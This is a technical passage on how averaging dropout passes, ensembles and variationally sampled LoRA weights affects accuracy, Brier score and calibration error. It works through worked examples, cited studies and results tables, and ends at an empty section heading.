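Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, used this inequality to show that the average of calibrated predictions may not be calibrated. Suppose mean confidence equals accuracy for each member of an ensemble and for the ensemble itself. The inequality then implies that the ensemble is no more accurate than its members on average. So if averaging calibrated members raises accuracy, the ensemble must be underconfident.

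Accuracy stays flat when the answers that change gain as many questions as they lose:

$$\text{accuracy}_n - \text{accuracy}_1 = P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})$$

In the six-option example, the second and third passes both disagree with the first on a quarter of the questions, and the answer switches. It goes from right to wrong on an eighth of all questions and from wrong to right on another eighth, so accuracy stays the same. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't show whether many answers changed or none did.

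### Which scores are guaranteed to improve

The multiclass Brier score and log loss improved in the example because both are convex functions of the predicted probabilities. A loss is convex if the loss of a weighted average of two predictions is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses.

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, set out the general result, a version of which Marshall and Proschan first proved in 1965. If L is convex and the predictions are exchangeable, then the expected loss never rises as predictions are added:

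$$E\big[L(\bar p_n)\big] \le E\big[L(\bar p_{n-1})\big]$$

The proof rests on the fact that an average of three passes is also the average of the three possible pairs:

$$\frac{p_1+p_2+p_3}{3} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2} + \frac{p_1+p_3}{2} + \frac{p_2+p_3}{2}\right)$$

By convexity, the loss on the left is at most the mean loss of the three pairs. Exchangeability means that reordering the passes does not change their joint distribution, so every pair has the same expected loss. The expected loss with three passes is therefore no higher than with two, and the same argument applies to n and n − 1 passes.

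Independent passes through a fixed network are exchangeable. Predictions can have the same distribution without being exchangeable, and adding one can then increase the variance of the average. Mattei and Garreau give an example in which the third prediction is a copy of the first, as would happen if a program accidentally reused a random seed. The average then gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3 to two independent passes, so its variance is 5/9 of a single pass's variance, up from 1/2 with two passes.

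The guarantee holds on average over the random draws, so an unlucky extra pass can still worsen the score. In the six-option example, suppose A is right and the first pass favours A, giving a multiclass Brier score of 0.30. If the second pass favours B, the score rises to 0.62. In the opposite order, the score falls from 1.10 to 0.62, which more than offsets that rise.

For losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, Mattei and Garreau also give a minimum improvement from each extra pass. With squared error and independent passes, the nth pass lowers the expected loss by exactly the variance of one pass summed over the options, divided by n(n − 1). That variance is 0.08 here, so the second pass improves the multiclass Brier score by 0.04 and the tenth by only 0.0009. The spherical score is a proper scoring rule but is not convex, so extra passes can worsen it.

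The same theorem applies to confidence because the maximum of a set of numbers is a convex function of them. The expected confidence of the averaged prediction therefore never rises with n on any question. The expected vote share never rises either, because each vote can be treated as a prediction that gives a single answer a probability of one.

Averaging more passes can lower accuracy because the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, jumps where two options tie and so is not convex. Suppose a question has two options, and each pass assigns probability 0.6 to one option and 0.4 to the other. If each pass has a 0.6 chance of favouring the right option, the average of three independent passes is right with probability 0.648. If that chance is only 0.4, the average is right with probability 0.352, and more passes lower this further. A test with equal numbers of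 both kinds of question has an expected accuracy of 0.5 for any odd number of passes.

Mattei and Garreau prove more generally that, under some conditions on how the predictions are distributed, accuracy on a question eventually rises with n if the sampling limit ranks the right option first, and eventually falls if it ranks that option last. Ties can break this pattern when n is small and even. In the 0.6 case, counting every tie as an error gives an accuracy of 0.6 with one pass, 0.36 with two and 0.648 with three.

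One example is a small image network that used 50% dropout to tell melanomas from benign skin lesions. On 443 test images, log loss fell steadily with more forward passes, but accuracy had no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that the network would classify correctly with unlimited passes and fell on the others.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to ECE

The theorem requires a fixed convex loss for each question. The Brier score of the chosen answer isn't one, because the option being scored can change. If A is right, a pass that favours A scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and a pass that favours B scores (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. Their average gives both options 0.3. The score is then 0.49 if the tie goes to A and 0.09 if it goes to B, for a mean of 0.29. This is worse than the 0.25 from each single pass, which cannot happen with a convex loss. The theorem covers this score only when the chosen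 answer is the same in every pass.

ECE is even further from meeting the condition, because a question's contribution depends on which other questions share its bin. An overconfident prediction and an underconfident one can cancel out when they are in the same bin. If more passes move them into different bins, ECE can rise even though both predictions have become more informative.

Suppose a network picks the same option on a given question in every pass. Half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The network gets all of the easy ones right and half of the hard ones. On an easy question, each pass gives a confidence of 0.9 with probability 0.8 and a confidence of 0.6 with probability 0.2. On a hard question, it gives 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.6 with probability 0.8.

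After one pass, the group at 0.9 contains four easy questions for every hard one, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The group at 0.6 contains one easy question for every four hard ones, so its accuracy is 0.6. The single pass is perfectly calibrated only because each group mixes easy and hard questions. With many passes, the confidence approaches 0.84 on every easy question and 0.66 on every hard one. The network is then underconfident by 0.16 on the easy questions and overconfident by 0.16 on the hard ones, so the ECE is 0.16. Accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.75 at every n.

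### How the Brier score can improve while calibration worsens

Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score shows what the extra passes gain in this example. Lamb and colleagues split the score into calibration and refinement, and Murphy's version divides the refinement term in two. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in two steps. Let a bin contain a fraction w_m of the predictions, with confidence c_m and accuracy q_m. Its expected Brier score is

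$$q_m(c_m-1)^2 + (1-q_m)c_m^2 = (c_m-q_m)^2 + q_m(1-q_m).$$

Let a be the overall accuracy. The average of q_m(1 − q_m) over the bins equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of q_m, so

$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(c_m-q_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(q_m-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}.$$

The calibration term, which forecasters call reliability, is zero for a calibrated model. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher is better. Outcome uncertainty is the score for giving every answer a confidence of a. If accuracy stays the same, so does outcome uncertainty. The Brier score then improves whenever resolution rises by more than the calibration term does.

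This happens in the example with easy and hard questions:

| Passes n | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.1650 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.0034 | 0.0331 | 0.1875 | 0.1578 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.0132 | 0.0465 | 0.1875 | 0.1542 |
| Sampling limit | 0.160 | 0.0256 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1506 |

The extra passes separate easy questions from hard ones, but the confidence values for the two groups are wrong. Someone with enough marked questions could fix that by replacing 0.84 with 1 and 0.66 with 0.5, which would remove the calibration term and lower the Brier score to 0.125. The single pass has no calibration error to remove, so its score would stay at 0.165.

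*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two different forecasters. Each predicts either 0.25 or 0.75 for a yes-or-no event and is perfectly calibrated. When both predict 0.25 the event never happens, when both predict 0.75 it always does, and when they disagree it happens half the time. Averaging their predictions raises the calibration term of the Brier score from zero to 0.031 but lowers the overall score from 0.188 to 0.156, while accuracy stays at 0.75. The paper also extends the decomposition to every proper scoring rule, including log loss.

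With more than two options, whether calibration gets worse can depend on how it is measured. ECE measures calibration only for the chosen answer, while the calibration term of the multiclass Brier score covers the probability of every option. Wu and Gales note that neither kind of calibration implies the other. In the six-option example, the true frequencies are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for the rest, regardless of the passes' outputs. One pass gives 0.5 to either A or B and 0.1 to every other option, so its multiclass calibration term is 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.20. As the number of passes grows, the term approaches 2 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.12. More passes therefore improve the calibration of the full set of probabilities in this example, even though they worsen the calibration of the chosen answer.

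### Calibration error from too few test questions

A test set of limited size inflates the measured calibration term. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the fraction of right answers in a bin will differ from the confidence by chance, and because the differences are squared, they can't cancel out. Siegert (2013) simulated 250 forecasts at a time with a true calibration term of 0.034 in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*. Over 100 repetitions, the usual estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average. With a correction by Ferro and Fricker, which subtracts the expected chance variation in each bin, the estimate was too low by 0.0012.

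This matters when comparing sample counts, because a larger n allows more distinct vote frequencies. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, worked out the case in which every vote and every outcome is an independent yes or no with the same probability p of yes. If each distinct frequency has its own bin, the expected calibration term is

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{D}{N} + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

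where N is the number of test questions and D is the expected number of distinct frequencies that occur. With 100 questions and p = 0.5, going from 4 votes to 100 cuts the part due to sampling from 0.0625 to 0.0025. It also raises D from 5 to about 22, and the part due to the small test set grows from 0.0125 to about 0.056. Most of the gain disappears from the measurement, although the model's calibration really has improved. Using the same few bins at every n avoids much of this problem.

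### Correcting scores for a small sample count

Forecasters often need to compare a weather model run 10 times with one run 50 times, and the larger ensemble has an advantage even if the models are equally good. They can estimate the size of this advantage and remove it. For an event whose forecast probability is the fraction of n independent votes in its favour, Ferro and colleagues give the expected Brier score as

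$$BS_n = BS_\infty + \frac{E[Q(1-Q)]}{n},$$

where Q is the chance that one run votes for the event. The last term is the sampling variance of a vote frequency, averaged over questions. If v of the n votes are for the event, and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if not, the corrected score for one question is

$$\left(\frac{v}{n}-y\right)^2 - \frac{v(n-v)}{n^2(n-1)}.$$

On average, the corrected score equals the score at the sampling limit. Suppose Jupiter gets seven votes out of ten. The raw score for "the answer is Jupiter" is 0.3² = 0.09, and subtracting the correction of 21/900 = 0.023 gives a corrected score of 0.067. For dropout, the correction is the sample variance of the passes divided by n. The ten Jupiter probabilities had a variance of 0.015, so their correction is only 0.0015.

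Both corrections need at least two runs, because the variation between runs can't be estimated from one. They apply to an option chosen in advance, or to the multiclass score if the corrections for all the options are added up. They do not apply to the vote share of the plurality answer, because that answer is chosen using the same votes.

The correction is calculated from the votes alone, without the outcomes. It can therefore predict how much the Brier score would improve with more samples, but it does not measure how well calibrated the limiting estimates are. In the six-option example, three passes per question are enough to estimate the limiting multiclass Brier score of 0.62, because squared error splits into sampling variance and a remainder. ECE doesn't split this way because it takes absolute values after grouping the predictions into bins, so the same correction can't turn the three-pass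 ECE of 0.1 into its limit of 0.2.

Raw scores can also lead people to choose the wrong model. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* considers an event that happens a quarter of the time. An ensemble with one member that predicts the event at random a quarter of the time has an expected Brier score of 3/8. A member that never predicts the event scores 1/4, which is better, even though it treats the event as impossible. With four members, the raw score is best when each predicts the event 17% of the time, and with eight members, 21%. The corrected score is best at the true 25% for any number of members, a property Ferro calls fair. Someone who uses raw Brier scores from a few votes to choose a language model's sampling temperature could therefore set it too low.

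The corrected score is fair only if the runs are independent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) makes this point about the continuous ranked probability score, which is related to the Brier score but applies to quantities such as temperature. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) compares forecasts without correcting for ensemble size, though it acknowledges that small ensembles usually give biased scores.

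Log loss needs a different correction. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2015) derives one for forecasters who fit a normal distribution to the ensemble. In the paper's simulation, distributions fitted to five ensemble members had an average log loss almost 40% higher than the true distribution's. The uncorrected score favoured ensembles that were too spread out, the opposite of the Brier score's bias. The formula doesn't apply to votes among a few answers, where the log loss is infinite whenever the right answer gets no votes.

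Siegert and colleagues recommend correcting the score when the ensembles differ in size or when the underlying distribution is what matters. The uncorrected five-run score is the relevant one for someone who will only ever run a model five times per question, because it includes the sampling error that their estimates will have.

Reliability diagrams need a similar adjustment. Spaeth and Roberts leave the measured slope alone and change the value they compare it with. Using only the vote frequencies, they estimate the slope that a perfectly reliable ensemble of the same size would have:

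$$\text{expected slope} = 1 - \frac{E\big[\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}$$

Here E and Var stand for the mean and variance over all the forecasts.

### Falling, rising, and falling then rising

When accuracy stays constant, the mean confidence explains many of the possible curves of ECE against n. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and equals it when all the bins err in the same direction. Expected confidence never rises with n. This leads to three cases:

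- **Falling.** Every bin is overconfident or calibrated at every n. As confidence falls, it approaches the accuracy from above.
- **Rising.** Every bin is underconfident or calibrated from the first pass onwards. Any further fall in confidence widens the gap.
- **Falling then rising.** A single pass is overconfident, but the sampling limit is underconfident. The mean confidence passes the accuracy somewhere in between.

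The six-option network can produce all three with the same predictions if only how often A or B is right changes. If A and B are each right on 30% of the questions, and each of the other options on 10%, accuracy is 0.3 and the limiting probabilities match the true frequencies exactly. If A and B are each right on 40%, accuracy is 0.4.

| Passes n | ECE at accuracy 0.3 | ECE at accuracy 0.4 | ECE at accuracy 0.5 |
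|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.151 |
| 101 | 0.016 | 0.084 | 0.184 |
| Sampling limit | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

In the middle column, mean confidence equals accuracy at n = 3, but the ECE is 0.05. The predictions at 0.5 are overconfident and those at 0.367 are underconfident, and ECE counts both errors.

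When every pass picks the same answer, mean confidence stays constant, so it can't be used to predict whether averaging will raise or lower the ECE. The effect depends on how the differences in confidence between questions compare with the differences in accuracy. If the confidence of a single pass varies only by chance, averaging removes the variation and the ECE falls, as it did for the dropout network with confidences of 0.99 and 0.61. In the example with easy and hard questions, a single pass has confidence levels 0.3 apart, and the accuracies at those levels are also 0.3 apart. As the number of passes grows, the gap in confidence shrinks to 0.18 while the gap in accuracy widens to 0.5, so the ECE rises.

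In this kind of network, the ECE can also fall and then rise as passes are added. If the two confidence levels are 0.95 and 0.55 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, a single pass exaggerates the difference between the groups, and the ECE is 0.05. It drops to 0.014 with two passes but approaches 0.13 as the number of passes grows.

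## Why does averaging forward passes often produce underconfidence?

Averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle. This helps when the individual forecasts are overconfident, but makes the result underconfident when they are already calibrated. Statisticians described this problem before researchers measured it in deep networks. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is never itself calibrated. Such an average, called a linear pool, also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities stay too close to the overall frequency of the event.

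### Two calibrated forecasters

The two-forecaster example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado shows how this happens. Suppose the forecasters predict rain using two different, independent instruments, each of which indicates rain on half of all days.

When one instrument points to rain, the other is equally likely to agree, in which case rain is certain, or to disagree, in which case the chance is even. The right forecast is therefore (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and by the same reasoning it is 0.25 when the instrument points to dry weather. Each forecaster is calibrated, but their average is not:

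| Two forecasts | Share of days | Average | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 |

The average is wrong by 0.25 on half of the days, so the ECE is 0.125. When two instruments both give 75%, their agreement is stronger evidence than one reading alone, but their average is still 75%.

### How the starting point decides the outcome

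Dropout passes all process the same input, so their disagreements need not come from different evidence. In the six-option example, they came from coin tosses, and averaging still lowered the confidence. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived a formula that applies whatever the cause of the disagreement. For a yes-or-no event with outcome y and forecast p, they define the deviation from calibration as

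$$DC(p) = E\big[(y-p)^2\big] - E\big[p(1-p)\big].$$

The first term is the Brier score, and the second is its expected value if the probabilities were right. The difference is zero for a calibrated forecaster, positive for one who is overconfident overall, and negative for one who is underconfident overall.

Since y² = y, multiplying out gives E[y − 2yp − p + 2p²]. Averaging several forecasts affects only the last term, because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. For n exchangeable passes, the formula becomes

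$$DC_n = DC_1 - \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,E\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big],$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from two passes on the same question. More passes therefore always push DC downwards, and the total drop depends only on how much the passes disagree. Half of it comes with the second pass and 90% by the tenth. If the mean squared difference between two passes is 0.04, four different starting points lead to these values:

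| Single pass | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 20 | Sampling limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very overconfident | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Slightly overconfident | 0.030 | 0.010 | −0.002 | −0.008 | −0.010 |
| Calibrated | 0.000 | −0.020 | −0.032 | −0.038 | −0.040 |
| Underconfident | −0.020 | −0.040 | −0.052 | −0.058 | −0.060 |

Like the ECE, the distance from zero falls in the first row, falls and then rises in the second, and rises in the last two.

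Ranjan and Gneiting's result also follows from the third row. Calibrated forecasts have a DC of zero, so the DC of their average is negative unless the forecasts are always identical. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) likewise reports that linear pools tend towards underconfidence as the forecasters become more diverse.

The formula also fits reliable weather ensembles. A single run of a weather model predicts either rain or no rain, a probability of one or zero, so it is very overconfident. Averaging many runs removes exactly that overconfidence and brings DC to zero. A calibrated dropout pass has no overconfidence to remove, so averaging makes the prediction underconfident.

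A DC of zero doesn't guarantee calibration, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. The formula also covers only yes-or-no events. With more than two options, the top confidence of the averaged prediction can't exceed the average top confidence of the individual passes.

### Ensembles of image classifiers

Researchers established the effect in real networks around 2020, mostly with deep ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Each network contributes one forward pass, and the prediction is again the average of their probabilities.

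Earlier studies had found that such ensembles improve calibration. Rahaman and Thiery argued that this was because the individual networks in those studies were overconfident. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using all 50,000 training images. They averaged the networks' predictions once as trained and once after calibrating each network with temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens its probabilities. The Brier scores here are multiclass.

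| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network as trained | 0.708 | 0.098 | 0.411 |
| Average of such networks | 0.784 | 0.059 | 0.308 |
| One calibrated network | 0.708 | 0.021 | 0.396 |
| Average of calibrated networks | 0.784 | 0.132 | 0.331 |

Averaging reduced the overconfident networks' ECE by about 40% but multiplied the calibrated networks' ECE by six. Accuracy rose by the same amount in both cases. Even the ECE of 0.059 was probably due to underconfidence, because in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments the best correction for the averaged predictions was to sharpen them.

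Most of their other experiments used small training sets and mixup, which blends pairs of training images along with their labels. The blended labels teach a network to be less certain. A single network trained on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, had an ECE of 0.207 without mixup and about 0.07 with it. Averaging 30 mixup-trained networks raised the ECE to 0.139. Averaging also raised the ECE on the other four image collections, most sharply on CIFAR-100, from 0.054 to 0.178 with 5,000 training images. It improved accuracy and the Brier score on all five collections.

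The CIFAR-10 experiment also included smaller ensembles:

| Networks averaged | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.464 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.440 |
| 8 | 0.134 | 0.435 |
| 15 | 0.139 | 0.432 |

ECE and DC are different measures, but the increase in ECE is close to proportional to 1 − 1/n, as the formula predicts for DC. Most of that increase had occurred by the time four networks were averaged.

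Averaging predictions from Monte Carlo dropout had the same effect. For models trained with mixup on the full training sets, averaging 20 dropout predictions raised the ECE from 0.066 to 0.076 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.049 to 0.091 on CIFAR-100.

Wu and Gales compared four network designs on CIFAR-100, training on 45,000 images and keeping 5,000 for calibration. The table compares single networks with ensembles of ten.

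| Network | Accuracy, one | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, one | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.421 | 0.492 | 0.029 | 0.116 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.760 | 0.813 | 0.117 | 0.025 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.789 | 0.827 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.048 | 0.032 |

LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, was fairly well calibrated on its own, and averaging quadrupled its expected calibration error (ECE). The larger modern networks were overconfident, so averaging improved their calibration. When Wu and Gales calibrated the members before averaging them, the average was underconfident for every design they plotted.

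They also combined the four designs with equal weights. After calibration, each design's own ensemble had an ECE of about 0.02, but their average had an ECE of 0.122. Leaving out LeNet, whose predictions differed most in quality from the others, reduced the average's ECE to 0.019. An average becomes less confident as its members differ more.

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) combined mixup with averaging, each of which improves calibration when used alone. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with and without mixup, then averaged four separately trained networks, four networks that shared most of their weights, or 20 dropout passes. Adding mixup made all three kinds of average more accurate but worse calibrated. Label smoothing, which helped single models in Huang and colleagues' tests, also worsened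 the calibration of averages, especially when the smoothing was strong. A training method that makes one pass well calibrated can therefore make an average of many passes underconfident.

On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, mixup harmed calibration only slightly. It raised the ECE of a four-member ensemble from 0.020 to 0.021, while accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. Wen and colleagues then applied mixup only to classes on which the network was overconfident, checking after each round of training. This makes the members more confident, so that their average is better calibrated. The ECE fell to 0.015, with an accuracy of 77.4%.

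### From one dropout pass to fifty

Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the number of dropout passes directly. The networks were image models that classify political pictures as real or AI-generated, so the numbers can't be carried over to language models. Gardoș fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B4, on 2,800 images and tested them on 600 others, with these results:

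| Passes n | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18 ECE | ResNet-18 Brier | EfficientNet-B4 accuracy | EfficientNet-B4 ECE | EfficientNet-B4 Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.089 | 0.048 | 0.982 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.977 | 0.064 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.113 | 0.041 | 0.985 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.115 | 0.042 | 0.982 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.947 | 0.128 | 0.042 | 0.987 | 0.060 | 0.012 |

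For ResNet-18, the ECE rose at every step, while the number of correctly classified images differed by only four between one pass and 50. Gardoș describes the effect on EfficientNet-B4 as weak. That network's ECE rose by 0.02 up to five passes and hardly changed after that. Both networks had a lower Brier score at 50 passes than at one.

The accuracy figures show that the calibration error was mainly underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed one, so overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers. With 50 passes, ResNet-18 was wrong on 5.3% of the images, so at least 0.075 of its ECE of 0.128 came from underconfidence. The same calculation gives at least 0.042 for a single pass, so the network was already underconfident before any averaging, as in the last row of the DC table.

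The individual steps in the sweep are not very reliable. Gardoș reports a separate comparison in which ResNet-18 had an ECE of 0.139 with 20 passes, compared with 0.115 in the sweep, a difference larger than any single step. But ECE also rose between one pass and 20 in the separate comparison, from 0.090 to 0.139 for ResNet-18 and from 0.055 to 0.072 for EfficientNet-B4. The 95% intervals for one and 20 passes do not overlap for either network.

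With dropout switched off, ResNet-18 had an ECE of 0.138, almost the same as the 20-pass average. This is expected, since a pass without dropout is a common approximation to the average over many passes with it. Gardoș concludes that the calibration benefits people attribute to Monte Carlo dropout don't require repeated sampling, because a single random pass did as well or better in several settings.

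Averaging instead improved calibration on pictures from image generators that were absent from the training data. Going from one pass to 20 reduced the ECE from 0.125 to 0.082 for ResNet-18 and from 0.095 to 0.062 for EfficientNet-B4. Flattening the networks' probabilities also reduced the ECE, so the networks were probably overconfident on these images. If so, the same network can need more averaging on one kind of input than on another.

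### Average first, then calibrate

Ranjan and Gneiting concluded that a linear pool needs recalibration even when every forecast in it is calibrated. They proposed passing the average through a curve taken from the beta distribution. For example, the curve 3p² − 2p³ leaves 0.5 unchanged but turns 0.75 into 0.84 and 0.25 into 0.16, which moves the rain forecasts closer to the correct values of one and zero. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) extended this approach from single probabilities to whole distributions, such as those for daily maximum temperatures.

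For neural networks, Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the probabilities first and then applying temperature scaling to the result:

$$p^{*}(k) = \frac{\bar p(k)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j \bar p(j)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is a single number, fitted by minimising log loss on labelled examples held out from training. Values below one sharpen the probabilities, and values above one flatten them. It is separate from the temperature used to sample words.

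For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. In the planet example, this raises Jupiter's average from 0.55 to 0.73 and lowers Saturn's from 0.325 to 0.25. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy can't change.

On the full CIFAR-100 training set, this procedure gave an ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.059 for the uncorrected average and 0.132 for the average of calibrated networks. It also had the best Brier score, 0.303. Wu and Gales reduced the ECE of their LeNet ensemble from 0.116 to 0.022 in the same way. Their DenseNet-121 ensemble was already well calibrated, and its ECE stayed at 0.016.

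Calibrating each member before averaging fails because it brings every member to a DC of zero, and averaging then pushes the result below zero. A temperature applied before averaging can work if it is chosen to calibrate the average. Rahaman and Thiery tried this with one temperature shared by all the networks. The fitted value left the individual networks slightly overconfident and their average nearly calibrated. The results were about as good as those from applying the temperature after averaging, which is simpler to implement.

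The temperature should be fitted on labelled examples that go through the same number of passes as later questions. A temperature fitted to two-pass averages corrects for only half of the eventual drop in DC, so predictions averaged over 50 passes would remain underconfident. In the six-option example, a single pass needs no correction, but the average over infinitely many passes needs a temperature close to zero. The number of passes matters less beyond about ten, because most of the drop has already happened.

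Fitting the temperature can also go wrong with few labelled examples. When Rahaman and Thiery used 50 images to fit it on CIFAR-10, the corrected ECE averaged 0.049, with a standard deviation of 0.029 across different sets of 50. With 300 images on CIFAR-100, it averaged 0.021, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Reusing the training images to fit the temperature did not improve calibration.

In Gardoș's experiments, temperature scaling worsened calibration on the test images. Gardoș fitted the temperature on passes with dropout switched off, and it flattened the probabilities of networks that were already underconfident on those images. The ECE rose from 0.138 to 0.255 for ResNet-18 and from 0.067 to 0.148 for EfficientNet-B4. Log loss roughly doubled, which is surprising for a temperature chosen to minimise log loss on similar images, so the fitting may have been faulty. On images from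 unfamiliar generators, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.145 to 0.080 and from 0.108 to 0.055.

### What recalibration cannot recover

A single temperature cannot correct underconfidence on some questions and overconfidence on others. In the earlier example, the averaged confidence should rise from 0.84 to 1 on the easy questions and fall from 0.66 to 0.5 on the hard ones. With two options, any temperature below one raises both values, and any temperature above one lowers both.

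Wu and Gales fitted six temperatures, one for each range of confidence. This reduced the ECE from 0.018 to 0.013 for DenseNet-100 and from 0.018 to 0.012 for Wide ResNet-28, but slightly increased it for the other two designs. More flexible corrections need more data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted a smooth rising curve to the average of two credit-risk models, which raised the log loss on new cases from 0.52 to 0.75.

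Even perfect recalibration can use only the information that remains in the average. In the rain example nothing is lost, because each average corresponds to one true frequency. Replacing 0.25 with zero and 0.75 with one makes the forecasts as good as possible. But three passes at 0.9 have the same average as passes at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Recalibration gives both cases the same forecast, even if the network is right more often when its passes agree. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the resulting loss the grouping term. In their simulations, recalibration removed nearly all of the calibration error but left this term almost unchanged. Reducing it requires a method that uses the separate forecasts, such as a second model trained on all of them.

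Gardoș found signs that the spread of dropout passes contains information about errors that the average does not. Among images with an average probability of being fake between 0.85 and 0.95, the half whose passes varied more had a higher error rate than the other half, by 2.5 percentage points for ResNet-18 and 3.0 for EfficientNet-B4. There was no clear difference for averages between 0.55 and 0.75.

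## What happens when more forward passes are run through a language model?

Running more forward passes through an overconfident language model usually lowers its calibration error and leaves its accuracy almost unchanged. Most of the drop in calibration error comes within the first few passes. The size of the drop depends largely on how much the weights vary between passes, and too much variation makes the model underconfident.

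### A sweep on audio questions

*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (Chen, 2026) varied the number of forward passes run through Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts sound as well as text. The model answered about 2,400 multiple-choice questions about audio clips.

Before testing, Chen fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trained matrices to them. Variational inference learns a normal distribution for each entry of these matrices, with a mean and a variance, rather than the single value that ordinary training finds. A forward pass can then use the means, which involves no randomness, or draw a new value for every entry from its distribution.

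The table compares ordinary training, the means, and an average over eight draws.

| Questions about | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, means | Accuracy, 8 draws | ECE, ordinary | ECE, means | ECE, 8 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine mammal calls | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.097 | 0.074 | 0.066 |
| Order and timing of sounds | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.262 | 0.186 | 0.156 |
| Complex everyday scenes | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.127 | 0.091 | 0.079 |
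| All questions | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.095 |

Over all the questions, using eight draws gave the same accuracy as using the means, with better calibration and lower log loss (0.61 against 0.67). But nearly three quarters of the total fall in ECE, 0.045 out of 0.062, came from the change of training method, before any sampling.

Chen then varied the number of draws. ECE fell consistently as draws were added, but each addition reduced it by less. Accuracy generally rose too, though with four or fewer draws it could be lower than with the mean weights. This is probably because each draw adds noise to the weights, and averaging only a few draws leaves some of that noise. The mean weights don't have this noise, so someone who can run only two or three passes may get more right answers from a single pass with the mean weights.

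Coverage is the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate below a limit, if it declines the ones it is least confident about. It followed a similar but more erratic pattern. With a limit of 5%, coverage was 41.8% after ordinary training, 56.2% with the means and 58.4% with eight draws, so most of the gain again came from training.

Chen averaged the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If two passes give the same one of two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.61, averaging the probabilities gives 0.80, but averaging the logits and then converting gives 0.93. Averaging logits can therefore raise confidence above the mean of the single passes, which averaging probabilities never does. The earlier inequality that guarantees falling confidence doesn't cover this experiment, so the fall in ECE is purely an empirical result.

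### Changing how much the weights vary

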